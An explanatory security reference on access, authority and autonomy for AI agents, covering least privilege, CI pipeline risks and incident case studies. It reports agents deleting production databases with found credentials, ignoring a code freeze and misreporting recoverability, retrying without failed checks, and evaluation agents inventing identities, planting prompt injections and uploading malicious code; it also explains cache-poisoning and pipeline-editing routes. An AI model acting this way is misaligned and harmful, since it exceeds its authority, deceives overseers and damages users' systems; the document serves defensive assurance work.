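# How much access and autonomy to give AI agents and self-healing systems: a cybersecurity assurance reference

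## What agents and self-healing systems do, and what their access consists of

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a cloud provider's control interface. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another until it has finished. A self-healing system is software that detects faults in a running service and repairs them without waiting for a person. The repair may follow fixed rules, or an agent may choose it.

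What an agent or self-healing system can change depends on its credentials, the keys, tokens and roles that a service accepts as proof of permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as directly setting the level of risk. Agents with too much access have already caused damage, as the next section describes.

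### A failing test, from request to release

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. A branch is a separate line of work inside it, where people can make edits without changing the accepted version, which is kept on the default branch. A deployment pipeline is a series of automated steps that test code and release it to a running service. Suppose a test of a shop's checkout page starts to fail, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, documents its Copilot cloud agent in enough detail to trace each step the agent would take.

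The developer signs in to GitHub, using their own account as the credential, and assigns the agent an issue, which is a written report of the fault. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository start the agent, and it hides everyone else's comments from the agent.

The agent then reads the repository and edits the code using its own limited credentials. These let it push (upload) changes to only one branch, normally a new one that GitHub creates for the task. Each change is signed and lists the developer as co-author, so an auditor can later see who asked for it.

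The next step is a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code from one branch into another. The agent can open one as a draft but cannot approve or merge it. The developer who asked for the work cannot approve it either, so if the repository requires approval, a second person must give it.

Tests of the agent's code run in a workflow, a scripted job on GitHub's pipeline service. When the job starts, GitHub creates a token for it that is separate from the agent's credential and limited to a single repository. The token expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Although the token belongs to the job, the job runs code the agent has just written, so by default the workflow waits until someone with write access has reviewed the changes and clicked a button.

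GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this wait for approval for teams that want faster results. GitHub warns that the setting may give the agent's unreviewed code write access to the repository. An agent confined to one branch could then reach the rest of the repository through the pipeline. A description of the agent's access therefore has to include whatever it can trigger, as well as what its credentials allow.

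After the reviewer merges the fix, again under a personal GitHub account, a release job has to authenticate to the cloud provider that hosts the shop. Cloud providers usually grant permissions through roles. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that has specific permissions and doesn't belong to any one person. Any party on the role's list of trusted parties can take it on and receive temporary credentials.

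GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes how the release job takes on such a role. GitHub issues the job a token that contains facts about it, including its repository, branch and target environment. The cloud provider checks those facts against the role's conditions. If they match, the provider returns an access token that works only for that job. GitHub's own token is even shorter-lived, and the documentation's example expires five minutes after issue. The older method is to store a long-lived cloud key in GitHub and present it on every run, which leaves a copied key usable until somebody revokes it.

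The environment named in the token is where the release goes. Production is the service that customers use. Staging is a rehearsal copy, where a mistake should waste only the team's time. GitHub's *Using environments for deployment* treats both words as names for a deployment target. Only the rules and secrets that an administrator attaches separate the two. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can restrict releases to chosen branches and list up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve before the job can proceed or read the environment's secrets. If a staging job can also take on the production role, the two count as one environment when judging an agent's access.

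The same path that carries a small checkout fix can carry much larger changes. Many organisations also use repositories to store text files that describe their servers, networks and databases, a practice called infrastructure as code. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes how one widely used tool works with these files. Terraform compares them with what already exists, plans what it will create, update or destroy, and carries out the plan once it is approved. An agent that can edit the files and get the plan approved can delete a database without having the database's password.

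### Repair without a request

A self-healing system starts from a measurement, without waiting for a person's request. It observes the service, diagnoses the fault, chooses a repair, carries it out, and checks whether the service has recovered. *A survey of self-healing systems frameworks* (2013) traces this sequence to work IBM published in 2003, in which a software agent would monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using stored knowledge of its environment, to meet policies users had specified.

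Most self-healing in this sense involves no language model. Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs ("containers") across many machines, restarts a failed container according to a policy an operator has set. The operator can read the policy to see every repair it allows, and the software needs permission only for those repairs.

An agent facing the same crash might restart the service, undo the last release, enlarge the database, loosen a firewall rule or rewrite the code. It needs access for every repair it might choose, and nobody has listed those repairs in advance. Its goal can also lead it to make harmful changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent told to maximise uptime, which disables security updates because they force reboots. The final step of the loop would not catch this if it measures only uptime, because the service is still up.

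### Access, authority and autonomy

An agent's access, authority and autonomy are easy to confuse. Access is everything it can read, change or trigger with the credentials it holds or can find. Authority is what the responsible person or organisation meant it to do. Autonomy is how far it may use its access without a person deciding or approving each action.

An agent that reads error logs every night and writes a summary unsupervised has full autonomy but read-only access, so it cannot break the service. It could still leak what it reads if it can send data out, which is why GitHub restricts its own agent's connection to the internet. By default, Copilot cloud agent has more access and less autonomy. It can write code, but a person approves every change before it reaches the default branch. Giving it a second repository would widen its access without changing its autonomy.

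An agent's authority can change while the other two stay the same. The developer who asked for a working test wanted the checkout code repaired. Deleting the test would also make the pipeline pass, and the agent's credentials allow that too. If the developer adds "leave the tests alone", the agent's authority shrinks but no permissions change.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and focuses on the gap between holding a valid credential and taking an action that a particular person delegated. It finds that the big cloud providers' permission systems can establish that an agent may call a given interface, but not that the call serves a particular task on a particular person's behalf. A control outside the model can enforce only the part of someone's authority that somebody has written down in a form a machine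 can check.

Changing one property can change another. For example, the setting that lets workflows run without approval increases both the agent's autonomy and what it can reach. Autonomy has degrees between these extremes, and a later section grades them action by action.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the standard way to bring access closer to authority. It is one of the design principles associated with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A modern summary, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, states that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

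A phone app's developer knows the app's job beforehand and can list its permissions before anyone installs it, but an agent's job depends on each request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should reach nothing else in the user's logged-in session. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. Clearing its context and working out new permissions is secure but discards useful information. Keeping the context means setting new permissions while it still contains text from strangers.

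Surapani and colleagues divide the rule into levels, and the checkout task shows why one level is not enough. An organisation can limit which tools the agent sees and check whether the current step needs the tool the agent has picked. It can also limit which object each call acts on (such as a single branch), how much data the call returns, and which permissions pass to any sub-agent, which is another agent started for part of the job. GitHub's one-branch rule limits the object, but it does not stop the agent from deleting the test on that branch.

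A program can use even a narrow permission on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, let its compiler (the program that translates source code) write to the compiler's own directory to store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

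Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to keep them separate. He proposed that the user pass the compiler a "capability" instead of a file name, meaning a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without the right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to pass.

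Agents recreate the problem easily. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives an agent broad write access to install security patches. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

The insider in that story had to be able to talk to the agent, but with prompt injection an outsider only needs to place text in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with a hidden line telling a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can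 fully prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Training and filtering lower the odds, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they pick up instructions as they work, since an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. In the checkout example, GitHub strips hidden text from issues and withholds outsiders' comments, but the visible text of everything the agent does read still gets through.

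David C advises assuming the worst case, in which an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call. He also cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent that reads bug reports from the public from pushing fixes for them. An organisation that wants those fixes has to accept some risk and limit the harm.

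### What assurance asks for

Assurance means having evidence-based grounds to believe that the risk stays within that limit. For an agent, it requires a claim about the harm the agent can do, evidence for that claim, and a statement of when the claim stops holding. For the checkout agent, the claim might be that nothing it does can alter production until a second person has approved the change, whatever text the agent reads. The evidence would include the one-branch limit, the approval step before workflows run, the conditions on the production role, and the results of deliberate attempts to bypass these controls.

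A claim that the agent has instructions to leave production alone would be much weaker, even if the agent had obeyed them in every trial. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. A guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets one in a hundred through, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed. Surapani and colleagues value such training because it reduces how often a model proposes something unauthorised, but they want an enforcement point, a component outside the model, to allow or refuse each action before it takes effect.

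A sound claim about a system can lapse when its permissions change, as happened with Hardy's compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. Surapani and colleagues say an agent should be approved again when it gets a new tool, when a tool's description changes or when it delegates to a sub-agent, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any new release of code. They also list a change of model or prompt as grounds for revoking an agent's credentials.

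The claim about the checkout agent lapses if an administrator switches off workflow approval. It may also fail from the first day, because GitHub by default lets administrators bypass an environment's protection rules. Unless someone has disabled that bypass, the claim fails for any agent that can find an administrator's credential.

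## How agents with too much access have caused damage

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent, a commercial coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, used a credential it had found that nobody had meant it to use. PocketOS and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, have both published accounts, which agree on most of the sequence of events. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about thirty hours after the deletion, when he still thought the data might be lost. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

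### PocketOS, step by step

The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that Railway attaches to a service, though nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own, but the model receives such rules only as more text. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive commands to git, the program that keeps a repository's history, unless the user asked for them. It did not mention storage. An enforcement point that held every deletion until a person approved it would have stopped the agent here.

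The agent needed a token to carry out the deletion, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. If PocketOS had run the agent in an environment that held only staging secrets, the agent would not have found a token that worked on production.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked on everything in the account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but that the easiest way through setup produced the broadest kind. He lists the types, so he is probably right about environments. A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion, though one limited to production might not have. The narrower tokens on his list limit where a token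 works, but Crane also objected that tokens can't be limited by operation. A token for managing production's domains should not be able to delete production's storage.

The agent then deleted the volume with a single call to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway already had the safeguard that was needed, a 48-hour window to undo deletions, but it applied to deletions made from the dashboard and not to those made through the API, which took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

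The backups also seemed to be lost. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Protection at this last step requires a backup that the agent cannot delete with any credential it can reach. Railway kept offsite copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, but Crane said that for more than a day the company could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

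The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS eventually recovered. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, which matches Crane's first post. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data again, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the same from Railway. Tom's Hardware reported a restoration "apparently in full" and included Crane's own update that Railway had recovered the data. The evidence favours a full or nearly full recovery, although most of it comes from Railway. The length of the outage is less certain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and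 Backups in 9 Seconds* gives thirty hours, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. In Crane's post, thirty hours is how long he had waited for an answer, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with gaps.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which the press called a confession. Live Science cautions that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, so the reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

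### A code freeze at Replit and a broad role at Amazon

Nine months earlier, an agent had ignored a much plainer instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in production was to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported in July 2025.

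Lemkin's freeze was a clear instruction, but it didn't change the agent's access. Revoking the agent's permission to write to the production database would have enforced the freeze whatever the model did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a similar change, the automatic separation of development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it himself and recovered the data. An operator who had believed the agent might have given up on recoverable records, so damage has to be assessed independently of the agent that caused it.

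The case at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is harder to judge because the parties dispute what happened. The Financial Times reported, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, that engineers in mid-December 2025 let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of them as saying that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

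Amazon published a rebuttal in which it attributed the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

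These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests. In its post, Amazon disputes the blame and the scale of the incident but does not deny that Kiro deleted an environment. Amazon is right that the role's permissions determined how much damage was possible, and that a person with the same role could have done the same. But the permissions do not explain why Kiro deleted a working environment, and the engineers who let it act alone gave up their chance to object beforehand. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to production, which addresses both the access and the lack of review.

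The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. In a post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while according to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. There may therefore have been an internal incident, but too little information is public to draw lessons from it.

### Four causes of dangerous action

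An investigator who knows what an agent did still has to work out why. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in early 2026, distinguishes four causes of harmful actions. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it found. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges how much its action will affect, for instance because it mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. Prompt injection redirects the agent to an attacker's task. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

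The PocketOS incident involved at least one of these and probably two. The agent was overeager in using the token, which is nearly identical to Anthropic's example. If its later explanation is accurate, it also made an honest mistake about which environment the volume belonged to. The database might have survived if either had been absent. The Replit agent broke an instruction, so overeagerness fits best. The AWS case could be either, because nobody has published the agent's record of the session.

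Anthropic keeps an internal log of such episodes among its staff, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes both, and the branch deletions in the first row of the table below, to overeagerness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds three near misses that a checker blocked. The table sorts examples from the log and the article by Anthropic's definitions. Anthropic did not individually label the rows after the first, so their entries in the last column are this report's judgement.

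| Task or situation | What the agent did or tried to do | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| User asks it to "clean up old branches" | Matched branches by name on the shared server and issued a delete, when the user may have meant only local copies | Overeager |
| User says "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name, possibly someone else's | Honest mistake |
| Authentication fails partway through a task | Searched settings and configuration files for other tokens | Overeager |
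| A deployment fails a preliminary check | Tried again without the check | Overeager |
| An upload to an internal drive fails (August) | Tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site | Overeager |
| User asks for read-only access to billing (August) | Reached for a role with full control of the cloud account | Overeager or honest mistake |
| A long-running session (August) | Attempted to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued further deletions | Unclear |

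The queued pod deletions in the last row would have done the most damage. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, and deleting these would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. Anthropic does not say what the agent was trying to achieve, so it may have misjudged what belonged to its task or chosen a drastic fix for a small fault. All three August examples come from an announcement promoting the checker that caught them, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to choose impressive ones. Anthropic is still admitting that its own agents attempted these actions on its own systems.

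Three of the seven rows resemble the PocketOS case in that the agent meets an obstacle (an error, a failed check, a rejected upload) and looks for another way to finish. Overeagerness is hard to train away because the same persistence makes agents useful. The problem occurs outside software companies too. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The user got the booking, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

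None of the cases so far involved prompt injection. This is weak evidence about how common it is, because a log of employees' own sessions is a poor place to look for outside attackers. Clearer names for environments help prevent honest mistakes but do nothing against an attacker's instructions. As Anthropic points out, an enforcement point that blocks the action works in all four cases, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

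### Agents under evaluation that acted on real systems

The fourth cause looked hypothetical in early 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. That summer, several evaluations went wrong in ways that made it harder to say whether models do this.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It had deliberately left their internet access open so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two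 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions meant for other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

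AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. However, AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure and contrasts it with containment failures, such as an OpenAI evaluation in which models defeated the controls meant to isolate them. In AISI's case, the agents had access to the whole internet but authority only over a simulated network and some downloads. Network rules that allowed only the download sites would have brought the agents' access much closer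 to their authority. AISI is now building such controls and will require a specific justification for internet access.

AISI identifies other contributing factors. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by leaving the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't specifically instructed the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

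Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations that a partner had built. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to the public repository that most Python programmers install software from.

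Part of the problem was the use of a false statement in place of a rule. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A model that has been told it is offline can mistake a real website for part of the exercise, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real site. Anthropic also concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

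By the definition Anthropic gave in early 2026, these are probably not cases of a misaligned model. AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the task it had set them, which sounds like extreme overeagerness. But inventing people to deceive a volunteer is hard to describe as slightly excessive helpfulness. By August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The first cause and the fourth now look as if they differ in degree rather than in kind, and an organisation cannot assume that an agent will avoid harmful means because its goal is harmless. It is still uncertain how far the models understood what they were doing, and AISI describes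 its evidence on this as mixed.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer's incidents.

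Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a made-up sighting to a police tip line on 18 July. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it reached one about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), was that the instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

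A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps of this sort, because its author has to think of each harm in advance. An agent whose job is to try things on random pages needs either a list of permitted actions, with everything else refused, or copies of the pages that send nothing out. Anthropic chose something close to the second option and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The police objected both to the tip and to the more than two months it took for anyone to detect and report it.

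### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

AISI's figures work out to ten runs in 122, or about 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten, out of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Neither rate transfers to an ordinary deployment, where filters are on and the task is seldom breaking into a network. Both are unreliable even for that one challenge, because the runs were not independent trials. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left online.

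The PocketOS, Replit and AWS incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many times agents with similar access finished similar jobs without incident. The number of failures is also uncertain. The PocketOS case is public because its founder was angry enough to post about it, and the AWS case because four people spoke to a newspaper about an internal report. A company that quietly restored a deleted database from a good backup would have had little reason to tell anyone. Unreported successes make agents look more dangerous than they are, unreported failures have the opposite effect, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but testing that would require counts of successes and failures for both people and agents.

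Anthropic has come closest to measuring how often such incidents occur. After finding its first three in a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, it widened the search to about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million may understate the risk, because in many of those sessions the agent had no real system to damage, and the original scan had missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's August announcement also reports that, among sessions a safety system had already flagged as suspicious, serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those in which people approved each action and 2.4% of those that used the checker. The share among all sessions must be far lower.

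An organisation that wants to know how often its own agent fails has to record the uneventful runs as well as the failures, and restart the count when the agent's access changes.

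## Finding out what an agent can reach and how far damage could spread

PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token that nobody had given it, so the company could not have predicted the damage from a list of the permissions it had granted. An access inventory covers all of the agent's access, whether granted or not, and takes four steps to make: list the credentials the agent receives, list those it could find, establish what each one permits, and work out what each permission can trigger elsewhere.

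### Making the inventory

Issued credentials are easy to list when an agent has its own identity, but many agents don't have one. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), which reports the worries of people who govern agents inside companies, describes agents that usually run in the "user context" of whoever created them, with that person's highest level of access. An inventory of what such an agent can reach has to start with everything its creator can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have a separate identity. They also recommend that organisations keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Without that comparison, an organisation may never inventory an agent that somebody set up informally.

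The search for other credentials should cover the machine and account the agent will actually use, because a developer's laptop holds different files. GitHub's *Compromised runners* describes where secrets sit on a runner, the machine that executes pipeline jobs. A secret in an environment variable (a named value passed to a program) takes one command to read. A secret inserted directly into a script is stored in a file on disk. GitHub also warns that a job may see secrets that another job on the same runner passes on its command line. It advises checking whether the runner can reach a cloud metadata service, an internal address where programs can get credentials for the machine's own role. Runners that an organisation operates itself need the closest look, since they usually have access to internal networks and may keep cached credentials, according to OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat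 Sheet*.

Credentials in logs are easy to overlook. GitHub masks secrets in logs mainly by looking for exact matches, so it can miss an encoded copy. In November 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its secret scanner, which already covered issues, wikis, discussions and pull requests, to workflow logs. The scanner runs after a job finishes and looks for the formats that known providers use, so a made-up password may not trigger an alert. Hostile agents also look for credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that an intrusion run by an autonomous agent system reached internal databases and service credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

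The third step is to establish what each credential permits, which can be more than its label suggests. PocketOS, for example, had created its token for managing web domains. GitHub's older "classic" personal access tokens cover every repository their owner can access in any organisation. If a team puts one in a workflow, everyone who can write to the workflow's repository indirectly gets the same access.

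A provider's management page can also fail to show a credential that still works. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how the company, which makes a coding agent, deleted the wrong token when it tried to revoke an exposed one for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The management page then showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked eight days later. When Cline revokes a credential, it now tests whether that credential still works.

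The table shows a possible inventory for a coding agent with ordinary write access to the online shop's repository. Unlike GitHub's own agent, this agent is not limited to one branch.

| Credential or route | How the agent gets it | What it permits directly | What it can set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Issued for the task | Changing files in the repository | Any workflow that starts when files change |
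| Job token | GitHub creates it for each job | Reading the code, by the team's default | Writing to the repository, if the agent edits the workflow to request it |
| Production cloud key | A workflow can read it as a repository secret | Releasing to production | Replacing the running code and using any password that code holds |
| Domain-management token | Somebody left it in a script | Unknown until someone tests it | Possibly deleting storage, as at PocketOS |
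| Shared cache | No credential needed | Saving files for later jobs | Running code inside the release job |

### Why editing a pipeline can amount to production access

The second and third rows follow from how GitHub runs workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the secrets each job will use and the permissions its token will have. An agent with write access can edit that file or add a new one. When the change reaches GitHub, the job starts, receives the secrets named in the file and runs whatever commands the agent wrote. If one of those secrets is a production cloud key, the agent can do anything in production that the key allows, even though nobody granted the agent a production permission. GitHub therefore tells administrators to assume that anyone with write access can read every secret configured for the repository.

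A read-only default for the job token doesn't prevent this, because the edited file can give the token more permissions. Replacing the stored key with a short-lived cloud role may not help either, because a job on the agent's own branch can use the role if the role's conditions name only the repository. A secret attached to an environment with required reviewers is safer.

Stopping the agent from editing workflow files is also not enough. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* distinguishes direct attacks, which change the pipeline's configuration file, from indirect ones, which change a file that the configuration runs, such as build instructions. The configuration runs the checkout test, so an agent allowed to repair that test can also run commands with the test job's credentials.

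In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans to tie secrets to particular workflows, branches or environments, so that a modified workflow would not receive them. Under the same plans, write access would no longer include the right to manage secrets. GitHub aimed to make both changes generally available within about six months. The inventory should record which rules each repository follows.

### Combinations that a line-by-line review misses

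The shared cache in the last row comes from the incident at Cline. In December 2025, the company added a workflow that used an agent to sort incoming issues. The agent could read the code, write to issues and run shell commands, and any GitHub user could give it text to read by opening an issue. It could not change the code or publish a release.

However, GitHub's workflows can cache files for later jobs, and this workflow shared its cache with the nightly release job. An attacker could hide instructions in an issue's title to get the agent to fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, and then to put altered files in their place. The release job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing secrets.

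A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, using the token that Cline had failed to revoke. That version stayed current for about eight hours and installed an unrelated, harmless program.

A list of the agent's permissions does not mention publishing. GitHub has since released Agentic Workflows, which runs agents inside its pipelines with read-only access by default and uses separate jobs for writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a team grants directly. Cline's agent also had read-only access to the code, so a reviewer who sees "read-only" in an inventory still has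 to check what else the agent can write to and which jobs read what it writes.

An agent may also control access it doesn't have. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls this gatekeeping. Suppose one agent handles access requests and another writes financial reports. The first agent can't open the payroll database, but it can approve the second agent's request to open it. A review of the first agent's permissions would show no access to payroll, yet anyone who can influence its decisions can give the reporting agent access to payroll. A GitHub setting that lets workflows approve pull requests creates a similar risk, because one agent could write a change and another could approve it without a person reading it.

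Such combinations can develop after a review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a procurement agent whose permissions a company checks only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

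Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can go. Cline's agent looks safe on the first map because it had received little authority. But the second shows a path from any stranger's issue, through the agent and the cache, to the release job.

### Measuring how far apart two resources are

Researchers often define blast radius as the set of resources a user or program can reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agent systems, describes work that finds this set by drawing permissions as a graph. For a large company, the resulting list is long and doesn't show which combinations to examine first. Parisel proposes a number for ranking those combinations.

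The model arranges the company as a tree. The company itself is at depth 0, and in a simple case its divisions are at depth 1, their projects at depth 2 and individual resources below that. For any two different resources, D is the depth of the lowest level that contains both. The distance between them is

F × 2^-(2D+1)

where F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Parisel calls the result a "compositional blast radius", although it is a distance between two resources and not a set of things that could suffer harm.

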